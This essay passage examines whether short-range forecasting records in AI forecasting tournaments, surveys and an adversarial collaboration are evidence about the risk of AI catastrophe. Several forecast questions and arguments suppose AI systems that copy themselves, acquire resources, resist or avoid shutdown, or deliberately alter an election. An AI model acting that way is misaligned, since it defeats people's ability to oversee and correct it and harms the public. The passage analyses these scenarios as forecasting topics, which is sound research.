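3. People who forecast the next few years well also judge distant risks well.

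If any of these assumptions is false, a large Bayes factor between the camps may still be correct, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe. Since 2022, several research groups have collected data relevant to these assumptions.

### Four surprises about AI

The 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025. AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more:

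| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
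| **All four multiplied** | **0.20%** | **0.0031%** | **65** |

The factor of 65 is too high, though it would be strong evidence if it were accurate. It is too high partly because multiplying separate forecasts treats linked answers as independent. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and nobody revised a forecast as the answers arrived.

The three benchmark figures also don't seem to be likelihoods, strictly speaking. A probability of 43.5% is far too high for one exact score, so it presumably refers to any score at least as high as the actual one. The actual score is then the threshold of a yes/no question, and nobody could have chosen that threshold in advance. Numerical forecasts should be compared by their probability densities at the actual value. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, including those for the year of the Olympiad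 gold, the four factors would be about 1.8, 2.3, 1.4 and 2.9, with a product of 16. If knowing one result would have given both groups most of what they needed to forecast the rest, the correct combined factor is probably closer to 2 or 3.

The size of the factor has a limited effect on the combined estimate. A reader who trusted the two groups equally would start from 1.7%, the average of their medians for extinction from AI by 2100 (3% and 0.38%). A factor of 3 would raise this to 2.3%, and a factor of 65 to 3.0%.

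Even this small update wrongly treats the two groups as the two camps. The institute selected the superforecasters for their past accuracy and the experts for their knowledge. Many superforecasters are skeptical about catastrophe, but so are some experts. The institute later put together a panel of 11 skeptics, two of whom were experts from the tournament. Several people on the opposing panel had strong public records of short-range forecasting.

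### All 38 questions

Multiplying only the AI results also picks the subject on which the experts did better. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

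Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The experts could still have had a large lead on AI. To cancel a factor of 65, the superforecasters would only have had to assign about 13% more probability than the experts did to the actual outcomes of the other 34 questions, roughly the difference between 90% and 80%.

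Educated members of the public were less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat the one that extended trends.

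A prediction of no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so the overall ranking mostly reflects subjects in which little happened. Someone deciding whom to trust about AI has reason to give the AI questions more weight, but the judgment would then rest mostly on a handful of linked results.

### A survey of mostly worried people

The survey of 421 people that AI Digest ran in the winter of 2024–25 was entirely about AI, so it comes closer to testing the camps. According to Epoch AI, three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030.

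People who expected the machines by 2030 also forecast faster progress on benchmarks, so their general outlook affected their near-term forecasts. But they weren't more accurate. Their mean score on the five benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for people who expected the machines later. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur 39% of the time. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference between the groups was tiny compared with the variation within them.

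Epoch AI doesn't give the scoring rule, so the difference of 0.073 can't be converted into a Bayes factor. Its analysis also compares respondents with short and long timelines, while the dispute is about danger. Binksmith and colleagues asked respondents how likely an extremely negative outcome was, partly to find out whether those who expected high risk or those who expected low risk would forecast better. They plotted the two groups' forecasts in May 2025, but Epoch AI's analysis of the final results doesn't compare the groups' accuracy.

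The date on which people answered the survey may have affected their accuracy as much as their beliefs did. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. A fair comparison of camps would have to separate early answers from late ones.

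Several prominent people in the concerned camp did well. AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, was 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third. This is only weak evidence for their camp, because staff could choose whether to publish their names and because most respondents were worried about AI. Worried people would therefore have taken most of the top places even if worry were unrelated to accuracy.

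Forecasters also didn't need an accurate view of the pace of AI to score well. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she expected too much progress on almost every benchmark and far too little revenue. She had predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach annualized revenue of about $17 billion by the end of 2025, but the survey's organizers put the actual figure at about $30.5 billion. The median respondent forecast $16 billion.

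### Twenty-two people look for a decisive question

The best evidence on how the camps' near-term forecasts relate to their views on catastrophe comes from the study that produced the medians of 20% and 0.12%. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptics who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

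The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, where they tried to summarize each other's views. In a survey at the end, both groups described the other side's arguments well. They still disagreed almost as much as before, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

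The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising ones and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organizers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, this is

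$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

The table shows some of the questions. The Bayes factors, calculated from the medians, are for the concerned camp against the skeptics, so a number below 1 favors the skeptics. The last two columns give each camp's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 after a yes and after a no.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Bayes factor if yes | Bayes factor if no | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / no | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
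|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.83 | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 5.8 | 0.90 | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
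| Experts agree on a theoretical way to give AI the goals its developers intend | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6.7 | 0.82 | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |

Every number is a separate median, often from a different person, so the figures in a row aren't always consistent. They are also rough. In a ten-minute question about a series of increasingly deadly AI disasters, the concerned group's median rose to 37% on the assumption that the disasters happened, but in a one-hour version it fell to 17%.

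The table supports the premise that the camps' scorable forecasts differ. On several questions, a single answer would multiply the odds between the camps by 5 or more. There were exceptions, including some questions about capabilities that benchmarks measure. The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group on questions about AI coding (70% against 65%) and AI solving new mathematics problems (20% against 10%).

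The questions on which the camps disagree are often not the ones that matter to their views on catastrophe. The camps disagreed strongly about whether the US would require testing, but the median person in each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk at all. Both camps gave a theoretical solution a 5% chance, so the outcome can't favor either camp's forecast, even though a yes would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry.

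### How far each answer would move people

Rosenberg and colleagues measured the relevance of a question by its "value of information", which is the average amount a person expects to learn about catastrophe from the answer. They used logarithms, so this is the log score that the person expects to gain on the catastrophe question:

$$\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{u} P(u \mid c)\,\log \frac{P(u \mid c)}{P(u)}$$

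Here c is the yes-or-no answer to the near-term question, and u is whether catastrophe happens. In the study's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. She expects the answer to give her 0.0104 nats of information about catastrophe. Knowing for certain whether catastrophe will happen would give her 0.500 nats, so she expects the near-term question to provide about 2% of that.

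No question was much more informative than this. For the median concerned participant, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether the five safety researchers would change their minds, at 2.4% of the maximum. For the median skeptic, it was whether superforecasters would, at 1.2%. Both questions are about the opinions of trusted colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected these people to change their minds only in response to important new evidence, and weren't just deferring to them. The questions don't specify what that evidence would be.

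Different people found different questions informative. When the study used each person's own best question, the median rose to 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of more than thirty rough guesses favors questions on which someone happened to guess high.

The finding about self-copying AI was the strongest question for bringing the two sides together. It asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that the best models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The study illustrates its effect with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

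| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the finding by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if testers report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now if testers report the finding, and less if nothing is found, because Yael will then worry less. The study puts the expected gap between them at 21.48 points, about 5% less than today. Averaging the two possible gaps directly, weighted by the study's combined probability of 22% for the finding, gives about 21.7, only one point less than today.

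Skeptics can't consistently expect near-term events to change their minds much, although they may admit that an unlikely event would. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which is the martingale property behind Ville's inequality. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. Four of the skeptics' median forecasts rose to 1% or more conditional on unlikely events. One such event was an AI deliberately changing the result of an election, which the skeptics gave a chance of less than 0.5%.

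A camp can have a clear median forecast for an event even when its members disagree about what the event would imply. Some concerned participants, for example, would be more worried if testers found self-copying AI, because it would suggest that powerful AI was coming sooner. One would be a little less worried, because it would show that the tests were good enough to catch the danger. Others thought the two effects might cancel out.

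Rosenberg and colleagues don't claim to have found the best possible questions, and they didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising events happened together. If ten events would each move a skeptic from 0.1% to 0.2%, all ten together might move the skeptic much further, or hardly further if they had the same cause. The most informative question for the concerned group, whether economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year, doesn't close until 2070.

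### Two ways to learn about catastrophe from a forecast

An outcome D can affect an outside reader's estimate of catastrophe in two ways. Let w_A and w_B be the reader's trust in each camp after seeing D. Then

$$P(U \mid D) = w_A\,P_A(U \mid D) + w_B\,P_B(U \mid D)$$

The outcome can change a camp's own estimate, P_A(U | D) or P_B(U | D), only if that camp's joint distribution links the outcome to catastrophe. It can also change the weights on the camps if one camp predicted it better, even when neither camp sees a link to catastrophe.

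The question about required testing is an extreme example of the second effect. A reader who trusts both camps equally starts with a catastrophe estimate of about 10.6%, the average of 21% and 0.1%. If the US requires testing, the odds move to 8 to 1 in favor of the concerned camp, and the reader's estimate rises to 18.7%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 3.9%. The reader's estimate would therefore depend heavily on an act of Congress that both camps regard as irrelevant to the risk.

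The calculation is correct if we assume that one camp is right about everything, but hardly anyone believes this. It would be more natural to conclude from the law that the concerned camp understands American politics better. To allow for this, the reader has to consider that a camp may be right about one thing and wrong about another.

The same applies to the speed of AI progress. Suppose the concerned camp expects fast progress and the skeptics slow progress, and that events favor fast progress by a factor of 8. Suppose also that the reader's estimate of catastrophe would be 20% if the concerned camp is right about the danger and 0.12% if the skeptics are. To keep the example simple, assume that speed itself has no effect on the danger. The result then depends on how the reader spread belief over the four combinations beforehand:

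| Fast and dangerous | Fast and safe | Slow and dangerous | Slow and safe | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

All three rows use the same Bayes factor from the forecasts. The reader in the first row treats each camp's views as a package, so being right about speed counts fully toward being right about danger. The reader in the last row treats speed and danger as independent, so even a Bayes factor of a million in favor of fast progress would leave the estimate at 10.1%.

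### Right about the pace, wrong about the danger

The adversarial collaboration suggests that many real disagreements are closer to the last row than to the first. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. If catastrophe requires such an AI, dividing each camp's final risk estimate by its probability gives a rough estimate of the risk once that AI exists. This is 20/88, or about 23%, for the concerned group and 0.12/90, or about 0.13%, for the skeptics. The camps still differ by a factor of about 170, so almost none of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 is about whether powerful AI will arrive by then.

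The two groups disagree about what happens afterwards. The skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that people would notice and respond to early dangers, and that killing every human is very hard even for a capable AI. The concerned group thought developers would be careless under competition, and that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Benchmark scores and company revenue hardly test any of these claims.

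Timing matters more than the figures for 2100 suggest, though. Asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd century or later. The concerned group estimated a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the skeptics estimated 30%. On their own views, skeptics like this one should raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 if progress is unexpectedly fast.

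People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about timelines. Epoch AI points out that someone might expect powerful AI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores have little to do with it, not because they expect the scores to rise slowly. It contrasts Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away, with Eli Lifland, who expected it around 2031. If both forecast next year's scores accurately, their records would tie and would give no evidence about which of them is right about what the scores mean.

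A view about catastrophe may also imply very little about the near future. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra objects to people who act as if anyone worried about AI must expect disaster within minutes. She put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026 at 0.5%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood of a skeptic who gave it zero probability will rise relative to hers by a factor of only 1.005. Her other forecasts for the same date are more useful for scoring. She gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research. Her median forecasts were 24 hours for the longest task that AI completes half the time on METR's tests and $110 billion for the three companies' annualized revenue. But many people who worry much less than she does could give similar numbers.

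The premise that forecasts differ because of views on catastrophe therefore holds for some questions but not others. If a question is about self-copying AI, a fairly large share of its Bayes factor should probably count as evidence about catastrophe. The share should be smaller for a question about benchmarks, and might be almost zero for one about a law on testing. No formula gives these shares, but the organizers of a contest could at least ask each camp, before the answers are known, how each outcome would change its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, as Rosenberg and colleagues did.

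### Are accurate forecasters more worried or less?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest, which they should have been if near-term accuracy favored one view of catastrophe. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are more credible.

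This result doesn't directly test whether accuracy carries over from one period to another. Accuracy could carry over perfectly and still be unrelated to forecasters' views on AI risk, if accurate forecasters disagreed about it as much as inaccurate ones. Either way, a reader who listened only to the most accurate quarter of participants would not get a clearly higher or lower estimate of the risk of catastrophe than one who listened to everyone.

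The comparison was also too small to rule out a modest relationship. Even if all 169 participants had usable scores, a true correlation of 0.15 would go undetected about half the time. And 38 questions measure skill poorly, especially when many answers are linked and most forecasters do about equally well. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear in the data as 0.15. The scores apparently also combine questions about AI with questions about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices, so they could hide a relationship specific to AI. The experts as a group were both more worried and less surprised by AI progress, which hints at such a relationship, but a comparison of two groups can't show that worry was the reason.

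The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring were less worried about extinction from AI, but that may reflect how well they knew each other's opinions.

### From months to decades

There is little direct evidence that forecasters stay accurate over long periods. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Their own question about 2100 covered a period roughly 130 times as long. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on forecasts of slow changes in world politics over 25 years. Experts were much less accurate over that period than over periods of up to two years, but on some types of question they still did better than simple extrapolation from past frequencies. This suggests that some skill lasts for 25 years, at least in a field with a long history of similar cases,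 but there is no such history for catastrophe from AI.

How much near-term accuracy supports a view about catastrophe probably depends on what produced the accuracy. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The tournament gives that assumption considerable support, because predictions of no change beat most individual forecasters. But the same assumption would score well in every year before a sudden change and very badly in the year it happened. Suppose one forecaster gives major upheaval a 1% chance each year and another gives it 3%. After ten quiet years, the first forecaster's likelihood is only 1.23 times the second's. If an upheaval came the next year, the second's would be about 2.4 times the first's.

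The concerned group relied more on theory, including the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. That argument could be correct without helping anyone predict a benchmark score. It could also be wrong even if the people who make it have excellent near-term records because they follow AI closely. In both cases, the record measures a different skill from the one in dispute.

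A near-term forecasting record is more relevant when it tests the same reasoning that produces the long-term estimate. For example, skeptics who say that society will respond well to early signs of danger can forecast how companies and governments will react to particular incidents. Concerned people who say that AI systems tend to resist being switched off can forecast what testers will find in next year's models. Accurate forecasts would support the reasoning itself, as well as the people who use it.

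### Results still to come

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so a yes would multiply the odds in favor of the experts by 9, and a no would multiply the odds in favor of the superforecasters by about 1.09. Other questions cover computer research spending, employment in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from those who forecast badly.

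Most questions from the adversarial collaboration also resolve by 2030, and they will be a better test because the participants belonged to the camps and chose the questions for their relevance. Most of the answers may be no, in which case evidence for the skeptics would accumulate slowly. A no on self-copying AI would favor the skeptics by a factor of 1.32, so about 11 such answers to independent questions would be needed to reach a factor of 20, while a single yes would favor the concerned camp by a factor of 25.

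AI Futures Project and AI Digest launched another survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts are for the end of 2026, so nobody can score them fully until 2027. If the organizers publish accuracy by respondents' views on risk as well as by their timelines, the results will be the first large comparison of that kind on questions about AI alone.

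The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks experts for forecasts repeatedly over several years. This suits a running log score, because the panelists can revise their forecasts as earlier questions are resolved. But not all of its results can be scored as probabilities. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that the institute's report presented some answers as experts' probabilities for different AI scenarios, when the experts had predicted how the panel would later judge those scenarios. The reader compared this to an election, where a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote, with only a small expected error, could have a chance of winning close to 100% rather than 55%. Using the report's figures as likelihoods would therefore have scored the experts on probabilities they never stated. The institute changed the wording of the report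 in response.
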